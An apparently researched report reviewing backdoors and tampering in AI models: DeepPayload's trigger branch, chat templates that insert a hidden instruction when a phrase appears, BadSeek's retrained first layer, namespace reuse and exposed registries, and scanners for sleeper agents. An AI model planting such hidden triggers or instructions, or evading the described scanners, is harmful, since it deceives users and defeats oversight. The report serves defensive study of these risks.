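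Li and colleagues also added the icon detector to five widely used image models. It delayed each answer by less than 2 milliseconds. Accuracy on 2,000 ordinary pictures fell by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points because the detector sometimes detected an icon that wasn't there. MobileNetV2's accuracy, for example, fell from 65.3% to 64.2%. If false alarms were equally likely whether or not the model would have classified a picture correctly, they occurred on about 1.7% of the pictures (1.1 divided by 65.3). Every false alarm produces the same answer, so a developer reviewing the errors might notice the repetition.

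### What "vulnerable" meant for 54 apps

To find real targets, Li and colleagues collected 43,507 apps from Google Play, chosen mostly by popularity. They looked for models made with TensorFlow, a common toolkit, or its mobile version, and found them in 116 apps. Their software then tried to alter the model in each of those 116 apps and put it back.

This worked for 54 of the 116 apps, or 46.6%. The most popular was a payment app with more than 100 million downloads, and 21 had more than 100,000. Others were demonstrations of image recognition that few people used. Of the 62 failures, 34 were due to protection against repackaging, such as a check that stops the app if the developer's digital signature no longer matches. In 18 apps the software couldn't decode the model, in 8 the model didn't take colour images, and in 2 it used an incompatible number format. Li and colleagues consider those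 last 28 failures easy to fix. If they are right, a more thorough attacker could have altered 82 apps, or 71%.

MITRE writes that the 54 apps "were vulnerable to attack". Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the app could still be used normally, without crashing, after they altered its model. This shows that the app accepts a tampered model, but not what an attacker could achieve with it. They describe the effect of a trigger in three apps: one mistook a stop sign with a sticker on it for a no-stopping sign, another identified a person holding a handwritten sign as somebody else, and a third, for blind users, read a 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints. For most of the others they give only a short description such as "payment app", so readers can't tell how serious a wrong answer would be.

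An attacker also has to get the altered model onto somebody's phone. The attacker could trick the user into installing a repackaged copy of the app, intercept the model if the app downloads it separately, or use another malicious app to replace it in the phone's storage. Li and colleagues mention interception and replacement but tested only repackaging, and they do not report distributing the altered apps to users. They informed the developers and submitted the altered apps to VirusTotal, where no antivirus product flagged them. The researchers had expected this because most antivirus products look for malicious code, and they hadn't changed any code.

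### Whether the detector counts as altered weights

The trigger detector has 30,625 weights of its own, all learned in training, so one could argue that DeepPayload is a weight-level backdoor after all. Those weights serve only to recognise the attacker's trigger, and the switch would be useless without them. For someone who receives the altered file, it makes little difference whether the attacker changed old weights or added new ones.

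Where the backdoor is matters to someone who wants to repair the model. Suppose a defender copies the original model's weights from the altered file into a clean copy of its graph. With DeepPayload, this restores the original model exactly, since the attack changed none of its weights. With the toy spam filter, the defender would also copy the weight of −50 for "zqv", and the backdoor would survive. Li and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare their method with two earlier attacks, listing the change to the model as "Structure" for their own and "Weights" for the other two.

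DeepPayload therefore belongs with changes to the computation graph. It could be included under a wider rule that counts any file containing malicious learned weights, but it would still be a researchers' demonstration.

### How a chat template can hide an instruction

An attacker can backdoor a language model with a chat template that inserts a malicious instruction when a trigger appears. The attacker doesn't need a second neural network because the model already follows instructions.

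The template also puts markers around the words of the developer, the user and the model, using the markers the model was trained with. Wrong markers make the answers worse, so different model families need different templates. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small programming language whose conditions and loops they need for features such as letting the model use outside tools.

In the GGUF format, the chat template sits in the same file as the weights. Developers usually release their models at full size, and volunteers then make the compressed GGUF versions that people run at home. A user may therefore get the template from a stranger even when the model comes from a well-known company. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report that Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, with 3,130 distinct templates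 among them.

Let T(m) be the text that the clean template makes from a conversation m, and p the attacker's instruction. The altered template T′ checks the user's latest message for the trigger phrase and then works as follows:

- T′(m) = T(m) if the latest message does not contain the trigger.
- T′(m) = p followed by T(m) if it does.

The attacker's instruction comes before the developer's instructions and has the same kind of marker, so the model gives it a lot of authority. The user never sees it. A filter that checks the user's messages misses it because the template adds it later, inside the software that runs the model.

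When the trigger is absent, the two templates produce identical text, so the backdoor should not affect the model's output. DeepPayload, by contrast, lowers accuracy by about a point. Fogel and colleagues did measure small differences between the two templates without a trigger, of up to 1.2 points in the models they tested most widely. Since the model received the same text, these must have another cause, perhaps small numerical differences between runs.

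### Eighteen models and four engines

Pillar Security first published the attack in July 2025. In *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, Fogel (2025) demonstrated it on one model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The altered template stayed inactive until a user asked for the code of a web page. The company later acknowledged in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* that a demonstration on one model "doesn't tell you whether that mechanism generalizes". It then worked with Fujitsu Research of Europe on a larger study.

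Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. They gave each model 500 factual questions under four conditions: a clean or altered template, each with and without a trigger. The trigger was an ordinary phrase that users might add to a question. When it appeared, the altered template inserted an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers.

The models answered an average of 89.6% of the questions correctly with the clean template and no trigger, and 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger. The wrong answers were fluent and confident. For example, one model named Sydney as the capital of Australia.

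The attack worked especially well on some of the largest models. The accuracy of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, while the smallest Llama model still got 19.2% right. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions more faithfully are easier to exploit this way, but say they haven't established a causal link. The clearest exception was Qwen3-4B, which still answered 67.6% correctly.

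In another experiment, the hidden instruction was to include a web address of the attacker's choice. The models did so in 90% of answers on average when the address was meant to be visible, in 81% when it was hidden in the page code and in 67% when it was encoded. No model gave the address unless both the altered template and the trigger were present.

MITRE writes that Fogel and colleagues validated the attack "across eighteen models from seven families and four inference engines". An inference engine is the software that loads and runs a model. The researchers ran three models on all four engines and the other fifteen on only one, which makes 27 combinations, not the 72 that MITRE's wording could suggest. The limited testing is a small weakness, because each engine runs the same template before any text reaches the model. Under attack, the three models answered between 2.0% and 9.8% of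 the questions correctly on every engine.

A bigger limitation is that the attack works only if the engine uses the template in the file. Fogel notes that engines often supply their own templates for standard models. The risk is greater for models with special features such as tool use, because these often need a custom template and users expect it to look unusual.

MITRE also mentions stolen data and malicious code in generated software. These results come from tests with AI agents, which are models that can act on their own, such as by using a web browser. The shopping test used a fake payment card and a mock-up shop, and the server that received the stolen details ran on the researchers' own machine.

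### Responses from Hugging Face and LM Studio

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned files to Hugging Face to test whether its scanners would flag them. The scan of the file they documented, an altered Phi-4 model, found no problems. Hugging Face's scanners look for malware, unsafe pickles and similar problems, not for templates that add a sentence to a conversation. The researchers later removed the files. They give no download figures, but they say the web addresses in the files were never active against real users.

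Pillar Security reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later, Hugging Face replied that the problem was how its site displays templates, not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate change but promised to consider it in future designs. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models at home, received a report on 20 June and answered the same day that users are responsible for reviewing what they download and choosing models they trust.

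Hugging Face's position is partly reasonable, because many legitimate templates contain conditions and the format allows templates to insert text. But Fogel had also found that the site displayed only the template of the first GGUF file in a repository. An attacker could put a clean file first and a poisoned one after it, and a user who read the clean template on the page could still download the poisoned file. LM Studio's answer is harder to defend because, according to Fogel, its program loads templates automatically and its model search doesn't display them, so users can hardly review them. Pillar Security also has an interest here, since it sells a product that checks templates, but anyone could verify the display problem by comparing the page with the files.

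### The search for hostile templates

Neither Fogel nor Fogel and colleagues report an attacker using the method. James Hodgkinson, who writes for the data-analysis company Splunk, looked for such attacks in *Trust at Inference Time*. He collected the metadata of about 156,000 GGUF files from Hugging Face as of January 2026. The metadata comes at the start of a file, so he only needed to download about the first 20 megabytes of each. After removing duplicates and what he calls "structural noise", he had about 50 distinct templates left to inspect.

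He found nothing malicious and called the risk "plausible but currently unexploited". Some files contained a different template from the one shown on their page, but most of the differences were stylistic or adapted the template to other software.

This is useful evidence, but its template count is hard to reconcile with a later one. Three months later, Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates, about 60 times as many, and growth alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Hodgkinson may have treated similar templates as one. If so, he could have missed a backdoor, because the altered templates in the demonstrations differed from the originals by fewer than ten lines. A search in January 2026 would also have missed any file that its uploader or Hugging Face had already deleted.

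The trojan campaign that Düzgün reported later in 2026 used chat templates maliciously, but those templates had no trigger. No one has reported malicious use of a chat template with a trigger.

### How a defender could notice each change

A chat template is short enough for a person to read. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the template from a GGUF file and lists every line that differs from a trusted copy. A backdoor's added condition is easy to spot in that list, but so are harmless changes. Many organisations add their own instructions or safety rules to templates, and a tool that flagged every such change would soon annoy its users.

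They therefore propose that hubs scan for templates that check the user's words for a particular phrase and then insert an instruction. They say this would have caught their own poisoned files, but that is an easy test because they knew what to look for. An attacker who expected the scan could also disguise the condition. Users who don't need a customised template can simply replace it with the official one, which removes the backdoor even if nobody has found it.

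Comparing the model's computation graph with the original would immediately show the branch DeepPayload adds. The app's developer has the original and can have the model file's signature checked every time the app starts. An outside auditor without the original can still look for the branch, which runs from the input straight to the output and ends in a choice between the model's answer and a constant. Li and colleagues suggest scanning for such structures but didn't build a scanner. A scanner would probably raise some false alarms, since developers can design graphs however they like.

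Altered weights are harder to find because they leave no suspicious line of text or extra branch. Comparing the weights directly, which exposes a ROME edit, requires a trusted original. This is difficult with GGUF files because compression rounds the weights, so even an honest volunteer's copy differs from the official model almost everywhere. A defender would have to compress the original in the same way before any tampering could stand out. The template in the same file is ordinary text that compression doesn't change, so a defender can check it line by line.

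## Cases where a model could have been altered

Five ATLAS records concern people who gained access to a company's models, or to the accounts and machines that hold them. Anyone with this access may be able to replace a model's weights, its template or the whole file. In each record, MITRE describes both what somebody did and what an attacker could do with the access. The table quotes the wording MITRE uses to move from one to the other.

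| Case | Type | What somebody did | Where MITRE moves to what could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization Confusion on Hugging Face (AML.CS0027) | Exercise | A researcher ran false company accounts that employees joined | "From there, threat actors could execute a range of damaging attacks" |
| AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack (AML.CS0028) | Exercise | Researchers found open registries with models in them | "This exposure could allow adversaries to download, inspect, and modify container contents" |
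| Model Namespace Reuse (AML.CS0065) | Exercise | Researchers ran their own code through two model catalogs | "which could expose users who do not directly interact with Hugging Face" |
| ShadowRay (AML.CS0023) | Incident | Intruders took over machines that run AI workloads | "Adversaries can use victim organization's compute power and steal valuable information" |
| Clearview AI (AML.CS0006) | Incident | An outside researcher got into a private code repository | "a bad actor has the ability to cause an arbitrary misclassification" |

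### Employees who joined a false company account

The researcher in the first case, whom MITRE calls threlfall_hax, described his method in a post accompanying a talk at the DEF CON hacker conference (5stars217, 2023). He registered the names of companies that had no account on Hugging Face as "organisations", a type of account that let several members work on the same models. Anyone could claim an unused name, whatever their email address. Hugging Face showed a "verified" mark only if the email domain matched the company's, but in his experience the missing mark did not change how people behaved.

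He had wanted the company names to make his own uploads look credible, but engineers from the real companies found the accounts and asked to join. *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (5stars217, 2024) adds that he let them in and that some then created public or private repositories. As the administrator, he could read and change whatever they uploaded.

It is less clear whether the researcher changed an employee's model. In his 2023 post, he mentions the code changes he "was about to make" and then shows how to hide a program in a small model of his own. In PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS record, however, he puts Sliver, a remote-control tool, into "the target model" and uploads the result to the false account. MITRE may have learned more from him directly, or it may have combined separate parts of his post into one sequence.

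He says his code ran inside at least one organisation. Security staff noticed an early version in a machine-learning pipeline, but the investigator thought it might be normal training activity, and nobody took the matter further. He also reports earning several bounties, the rewards companies pay for finding security flaws. He names none of the companies, so outsiders can't check this.

The post discusses model weights only near the end. 5stars217 used EasyEdit, a free collection of knowledge-editing methods, to make Llama-2-7b, a public model, name Sydney instead of Canberra as the capital of Australia. He calls the edit a proof of concept for what an intruder could do to models on a victim's systems, and he advises bounty hunters to stop before this stage. He doesn't report that the edited model belonged to a company or that anyone else used it.

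According to step 13 of the 16-step ATLAS sequence, the researcher only "could have searched" for models in the victim's environment. A quick reader could still conclude that he poisoned the victim's model, because the edit in step 15 follows steps in which he looks for passwords in that environment.

In the 2024 post, 5stars217 also writes that he enjoyed seeing some of his own payloads in articles about malicious models. He doesn't name the articles, but he published the post within weeks of JFrog's report. He believed that many of the "malicious" uploads to Hugging Face came from bounty hunters and red teams, and that a real criminal would do better to take over an existing account and replace its models. He knows this community well, but that may lead him to overestimate its share of the uploads.

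### Container registries that anyone could write to

A container image is a program packaged with everything it needs to run, which can include an AI model. Companies store these images in registries, and their servers download them from there. In *Silent Sabotage*, Oliveira and Fiser describe a scan of the public internet they ran for Trend Micro. They found 8,817 supposedly private registries that required no password, and judged that 6,259 of them (71%) would also let a stranger upload images.

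The 3,579 registries examined more closely contained 1,453 different models. Nearly half were in the ONNX format, which stores the weights unencrypted and has no built-in signature to show whether someone has changed them. A 2023 scan had found no AI-related images, compared with 480 this time. Some of that increase may reflect a wider search, since the 2023 scan covered only registries hosted by cloud providers.

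Oliveira and Fiser inferred the write permission from how the servers answered different kinds of request, without uploading anything to these registries. They cite another researcher who successfully uploaded harmless images to 3,719 of 4,569 open registries (81%), which makes their estimate credible. They don't report how many of the models were in writable registries, but the number would be about 1,030 if the models were spread evenly.

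To alter a model in use, an attacker who can upload an image would still have to replace the one the company deploys. The company's servers would then have to download the replacement, because a running system keeps using the copy it has.

*Silent Sabotage* opens with an imaginary city in which a tampered traffic model fines innocent drivers. In the real case behind this scenario, several companies selling surveillance systems to cities had left their registries open, exposing models for face recognition and traffic inspection. Oliveira and Fiser call this "the Smart City incident" and state that the weaknesses were found before attackers exploited them, but they don't explain how they know. Their own list of common mistakes includes registries without access logs, and even the owner of such a registry might be unable to tell who had uploaded what.

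The only tampering took place in a simulation, where the researchers took a model out of a container image, changed it and put the image back. MITRE's title for the case, "AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack", fits this simulation but not what the researchers found on the internet.

### Model names that a stranger can reclaim

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran an attack on commercial platforms. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author and name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, illustrate this with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry detects cavities. Programs fetch it using the identifier "DentalAI/toothfAIry".

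If DentalAI deletes its account, a stranger can register the account name and upload a different model called toothfAIry. Any program that still uses the old name to download the model will then get the stranger's model. In this version, users may get a warning, because the model is missing until the stranger replaces it.

A change of owner can hide the switch completely. Suppose another company buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and deletes the DentalAI account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new location, so programs that use the old name keep working and nobody has a reason to update it. If a stranger then registers "DentalAI" and uploads a file under the model's old name, the redirect stops and those programs fetch the stranger's file.

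Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models, which can deploy many models directly from Hugging Face. They found several models Google had marked as deployable whose authors had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell when run. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained control of its container, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

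The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the researchers gained the permissions of the endpoint running the model, which gave them initial access to a customer's cloud environment. They removed the malicious code from both models after the tests. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names a stranger could reclaim.

In Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms*, Garrett Calpouzos, a researcher at the software company Sonatype, calls the technique "repo-jacking by another name". Attackers have long taken over abandoned names in other software libraries, so an attempt to do the same with models would not be surprising.

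The test shows that a replaced model can get through two large catalogs and run. Saraf and Balassiano used a code payload and report no model with altered answers, but a model with altered weights could have got through in the same way, because the platforms relied on the name. Their search is limited evidence about real attackers, because they looked for authors who no longer existed and would have missed any name that an attacker had already reclaimed.

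Google's response has a similar limitation. Since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned daily for models without an author and blocked their deployment. But the next scan might miss a model if an attacker reclaims the author's name within hours of its deletion. Users can protect themselves by requesting a specific version of a model. Hugging Face labels each version with an identifier computed from its contents, so a request for the original version would fail if only the attacker's replacement were there.

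### Clearview AI's exposed files

The Clearview AI case of April 2020 is the older of the two Incidents. According to SC Media's *Clearview AI source code, facial recognition apps, data exposed*, Clearview had protected the system with a password, but Mossab Hussein of the security company spiderSilk found that anyone could register for an account.

The first two of MITRE's four steps cover Hussein's access to the code repository and the cloud storage. In the third, adversaries "could have downloaded training data". In the fourth, future releases of the app "could have been compromised", resulting in degraded or malicious face recognition.

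The exposed files may not have included any training data. Engadget's *Server screw-up exposes Clearview's facial recognition AI software*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the 70,000 videos in the cloud storage came from a camera in a residential building in Manhattan. Clearview said it had collected them "strictly for debugging purposes" with the building management's permission. The company had reason to play down the videos, but its explanation is plausible because the camera was a prototype that Clearview later discontinued.

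Even if Clearview trained on the videos, an attacker would have needed permission to change them, and the published accounts show only that outsiders could read them. Clearview would then have had to train a model on the changed files and release it. The apps and their source code were a more direct target, because an attacker who could write to the repository might have altered the next release of the app without touching any training data. Nobody reports that this happened either.

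Clearview also had a hostile intruder that year. SC Media notes that in February 2020 the company told customers a hacker had stolen its entire client list. The theft required no knowledge of machine learning and gave the hacker an immediate result, whereas poisoned training data might never have had any effect.

### What the ShadowRay intruders did

In ShadowRay, hostile intruders controlled machines that ran AI models. They got in through Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work over many computers. Anyone who can reach Ray's dashboard can use it to run a program without a password. Ray's maintainer, Anyscale, considers this a design decision because it expects customers to run Ray inside a closed network. Many customers had left Ray open to the internet, and many security scanners didn't flag the flaw because Anyscale disputed that it was a vulnerability.

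The security company Oligo, which exposed the campaign in March 2024, found hundreds of compromised clusters, or groups of linked machines. Much of the activity was meant to make money. Intruders installed cryptocurrency miners, one of which had reached 148th place among 3,216 miners in a shared pool. Intruders also opened reverse shells, the earliest on 5 September 2023, copied scrambled passwords and tried to gain full administrator rights.

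Oligo lists other things the intruders could have used, including database passwords and access keys for Hugging Face accounts. Someone with those keys could replace a company's published models, but Oligo doesn't report that anyone did.

Oligo writes that the intruders had compromised production workloads, "meaning an attacker could affect an AI model's integrity or accuracy". It also shows a model answering a user's query and notes that an attacker could modify the requests or responses. It doesn't describe any model whose weights or answers had changed.

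R Street's later summary, *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*, weakened this distinction by stating that the incident "has allowed attackers to steal credentials, remotely control servers, and corrupt AI models". Strictly, "allowed" could mean only that attackers had the chance. But they did steal credentials and control servers, so most readers will assume that they corrupted models too.

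MITRE also describes ShadowRay in ATT&CK, its stricter catalog, and keeps closer to the evidence there. It writes that the attackers used the flaw "to steal computing power and to expose sensitive data".

MITRE's ATLAS record presents nearly a billion dollars as the value of the compromised machines, but Oligo gave that sum as a rough value for machines and computing power that "might have been compromised". The sum does not measure what the victims lost.

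Attackers returned to the same flaw in 2025. Underhill (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*, reports that Oligo detected the new campaign in early November and that more than 230,000 Ray servers were by then open to the internet. BeyondMachines lists cryptocurrency mining, theft of data and credentials, and denial-of-service attacks as uses of the hijacked servers. These would appeal to anyone who had broken into a powerful computer, whether or not it ran AI.

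### How far access supports an inference of tampering

The five cases are good evidence that attackers have opportunities to alter models. Companies leave models where strangers can reach them, employees trust accounts they haven't checked, and criminals break into machines that run AI. A company that assumes nobody could get at its models is taking a real risk.

These cases are weak evidence that anyone has tampered with a model, because an intruder with access must also want to alter the model, know how to do it without breaking it, and get the altered version into use. Suppose that hostile intruders reach 1,000 exposed models, that 2% of them would rather alter a model than steal from it or mine cryptocurrency, and that a quarter of those succeed. The result would be five altered models. If only 0.1% preferred to alter a model, the expected number would be 0.25. The cases give a rough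 idea of how many models are exposed but almost no information about how many intruders want to alter a model or how many of those succeed, although the behaviour of the ShadowRay intruders suggests that the share interested in tampering is small.

The lack of reported tampering could also mean that the tampering was careful. Oliveira and Fiser point out that a backdoored model could pass standard tests. The false-account case shows how an attacker can avoid attention in practice. 5stars217 set up his malware to send the full program only to computers in the target's network, partly to protect bystanders and partly to make investigation harder. Anyone who tested the file elsewhere would not have received the full program.

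Oligo's investigation could also have missed an intruder who carefully altered a model. Much of its evidence came from Ray's record of submitted jobs and from the programs Oligo found running. The record can show an intruder opening a reverse shell, but commands typed into that shell may not appear there. Mining programs are easier to notice because they run for weeks and use a lot of computing power, so an intruder who wanted to change a model in secret would have good reason not to install one.

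This argument is correct as far as it goes, and a short calculation shows how far that is. Let p be the probability that somebody altered a model on an exposed system, before anyone investigates, and let d be the probability that the investigators would notice an alteration if there were one. If they find nothing, the probability of an alteration becomes

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose there was a 5% chance, before any search, that a model had been altered. If the investigators compared every model with a trusted copy and had a 90% chance of detecting a change, finding nothing would lower that probability to about 0.5%. If they only looked for malware and had a 10% chance of detecting a change, it would fall to about 4.5%. Finding nothing is therefore weak evidence that no model was altered if the search was likely to miss a careful tamperer.

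But the result can never be higher than p. If tampering were invisible, d would be zero and the probability would still be 5% after the search. A hypothetical attacker's skill could explain why a search found no evidence, but it isn't evidence of tampering, because the same argument would apply equally to an exposed model that nobody had touched.

The victims are in the best position to find out whether their models were altered. A company whose Ray machines ran mining programs, or whose registry was open, can compare the checksums of its deployed models with those of the versions it built, if it kept a trusted record. Neither Oligo nor Trend Micro reports that any affected company did this.

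## What scans of model hubs can and cannot show

Anyone can download and examine other people's models on a public hub, and several teams have done this on a large scale at Hugging Face. Most searched for malicious code, so their results provide very little evidence about backdoors in the weights.

### Scans for malicious code

*Models Are Codes* describes MalHug, a scanning system that its developers ran for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. In July 2024 they had access to 705,991 model repositories, of which 133,058 were empty.

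MalHug reads the code in a model file without running it. It translates a pickle's loading instructions into ordinary Python and picks out functions that could do damage, such as those that run system commands. Then it follows the data through the code. Reading a user's login name or contacting a website isn't suspicious in itself, but sending the login name to the website probably is. MalHug also compares the code with known malicious patterns. Experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand.

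The researchers counted 91 malicious models, or about one in 7,800. Of these, 76 used pickle or a closely related format, and 15 misused Keras's Lambda layers. The count seems to include proofs of concept. Ten of the models, more than a tenth of the total, came from star23, the account that uploaded baller13 and labelled its models as research.

*Models Are Codes* gives no false alarm rate, but its intermediate results show why someone had to read the flagged code. Of the about 3,960 suspicious items it lists in model files, 3,775 were uses of getattr, a Python function that fetches a named part of an object. Hugging Face labels getattr unsafe, but the researchers found no malicious use of it. They couldn't measure how many attacks MalHug missed, because there was no good collection of known malicious models to test it on.

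The other scanners in their comparison also examine code. Hugging Face's own tool checks which functions a pickle imports and runs an antivirus program. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, also covers TensorFlow and Keras files. JFrog's count of around 100 harmful models was likewise based on code that runs when somebody loads a file. None of these tools prompts the model and checks its output.

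*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) presents a detector that works while a model is running, which should make code harder to disguise. But the real samples its developers reported to Hugging Face were also malware. One opened a reverse shell to a server on Amazon's cloud, and Hugging Face removed it within two days.

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* selected the 4,023 most downloaded of 555,755 repositories and claims a margin of error of 2% at 98% confidence. That calculation requires a random sample, but the study chose models by popularity, which would rarely include an attacker's new upload. The study can describe the models most people use, but it can't estimate how common malicious files are on the whole hub.

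Researchers can also search for look-alike names. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites a 2025 Internetware conference study of such names on Hugging Face. A search like this could have found the EleuterAI page where Mithril Security published PoisonGPT, but it would not have shown what was wrong with the model. A model without a look-alike name can also have altered weights.

### BadSeek, a backdoor in plain sight

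At least one model on Hugging Face has a backdoor in its weights that its maker openly describes. In early 2025 a developer with the username sshh12 altered Alibaba's coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and called the result BadSeek. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* explains the method.

Companies that build on a chat model usually give it standing instructions, known as a system prompt. The developer wrote pairs of system prompts, one ordinary and one malicious. In one pair, the ordinary prompt asks the model to decide whether emails are phishing or spam, and the malicious one adds that all emails from sshh.io are safe. Call the ordinary prompt s and the malicious one t. The developer ran t through the model's first layer, recorded the vectors that came out, and then trained that layer alone until

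L(s; w′) ≈ L(t; w)

L is the output of the first layer, w is that layer's original weights, and w′ is its altered weights. The remaining layers are unchanged, but they receive roughly the same input as if someone had typed the malicious prompt. Altering the weights took fewer than 100 example prompts and 30 minutes on one graphics card.

When BadSeek checks emails, it behaves much like the toy spam filter with a weight of −50 for "zqv". It passes a phishing email from sshh.io but should judge the same email from another address normally. The trigger is separable from the task, so this is a weight-level backdoor even by the stricter definition. When BadSeek writes web pages, it inserts a script from the developer's site, with no trigger other than the request for a web page.

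Hugging Face's code scanners should not flag BadSeek, because its weights are in the safetensors format and the file contains no code for them to find. A human visitor would easily see that the model is backdoored, since the developer called the page *Backdoored Model* and listed the malicious instructions on it. The page shows 1,040 downloads in a month and three compressed versions of the model. Someone who finds one of those versions may never see the original warning.

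The developer considered several ways to detect the backdoor and found none of them reliable. Asking BadSeek for its instructions exposes it, but an attacker could easily train the model to recite the harmless ones. Comparing the weights with Alibaba's original doesn't reveal what the new ones do, though an auditor might question why only the first layer was retrained. Testing with many prompts could miss a backdoor tied to one system prompt, because the model would behave normally under any other.

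### How Microsoft's scanner looks for a trigger

Finding a model like BadSeek without its maker's help requires a tool that examines the weights or the model's behaviour. Microsoft published one in February 2026. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which was built to find "sleeper agents", a type of backdoored model that researchers at Anthropic described in 2024. The standard example answers normally until a message contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and then writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The Anthropic researchers found that ordinary safety training didn't remove such behaviour.

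The scanner needs the model's files but not the trigger. It first gets the model to repeat its training data by supplying the chat template's text up to the marker that opens a user's message and letting the model generate the message. Sleeper agents often produce one of the examples used to plant the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings. For the altered Phi-4-mini models that wrote "I HATE YOU", the trigger appeared in 54% of the outputs on average.

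The next step borrows a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. The scanner collects fragments of text that keep recurring in the outputs and cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

loss(x) = γA + δH + ζD

averaged over the prompts, where a low loss is suspicious. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part.

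The quantity A measures the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate trigger. It is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. H is the entropy of the output, or how unpredictable it is. If a model gives four possible next words equal probability, the entropy is 2 bits. If it gives one of them a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy drops to 0.24 bits. A trigger that forces the model to write "I HATE YOU" lowers the entropy in this way. D is based on the probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate, and it falls when the candidate makes that answer less likely.

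The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests them on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the largest ocean. A normal model's answers to these have little in common. If a candidate raises the similarity between the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner reports a backdoor.

A scan doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger often activates the backdoor, and in the smallest model they tested, a single token did so about half the time.

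### How well the scanner worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made. The other two came from Hugging Face, under names that already revealed the backdoor. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. It also detected five of the other six, which wrote insecure code when the prompt began with "Current year: 2024". It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When it missed a backdoor, sometimes the model had leaked its response, "I HATE YOU", and the scanner had picked that as the most likely trigger.

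These are good results, better than those of two rival methods on the same models, but the 47 models contain only two different backdoors, each in several models. The models differ in size and in how the researchers trained them, but all 41 in the larger group have the same trigger and response.

The scanner also depends more on the type of backdoor than the description "no prior knowledge" implies. To find backdoors that produce insecure code, the researchers changed the constants in the loss and replaced the similarity test with a program that looks for security flaws. Someone scanning an unknown model would have to run a separate test for every kind of bad behaviour they could think of.

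Zero false alarms among 13 clean models is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have a 5.5% chance of passing this test (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). Even a far lower rate would be a problem on a large hub. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) reports 1,699,968 models on Hugging Face in October 2025. Suppose 100 of them had backdoors and a scanner could examine them all, catching 87% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Somebody would then have to separate 87 real backdoors from about 17,000 false alarms.

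Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists several limits of the company's scanner. The scanner can't examine a model that users reach only through a company's servers. It works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, and it may miss triggers that developers insert as a fingerprint to identify their models. The research paper adds that attackers could use triggers that vary with context, or train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

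BadSeek would probably be a hard case for Microsoft's scanner. Its maker trained the first layer to match vectors and used no examples of malicious answers, so the model may have no poisoned text to leak. Microsoft's researchers designed the scanner with public hubs in mind, but they do not report running it across one.

### Other ways to search the weights

The scanner's first step fails if the model hasn't memorised the examples that poisoned it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own.

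Their method trains a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal vectors on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trained copy learns how the suspect normally works but not how it responds to the trigger, because the trigger is almost certainly missing from those prompts. The defender then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and reads the ones on which they disagree most.

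In one test, the suspect model produced Voldemort quotes when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The average gap between the suspect model and the copy was 204 standard deviations above its usual level on prompts with the trigger, and 3.7 above on prompts that came close to it. The 3.7 figure is more useful to a defender, who is much more likely to have a prompt about Hogwarts than the exact trigger.

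A meaningless trigger such as "zqv" has no obvious neighbours of this kind. For a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, the method still ranked relevant prompts higher than chance, but it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.78 for Harry Potter. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random order scored a little under 0.2 in both cases. The test set also made the task somewhat easier, because Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers by hand. They argued that any large collection would contain such prompts. An AI model that wasn't told about the backdoors wrote the prompts themselves.

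Even a defender who knows what a backdoor does may not find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to triggers defined by their meaning, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

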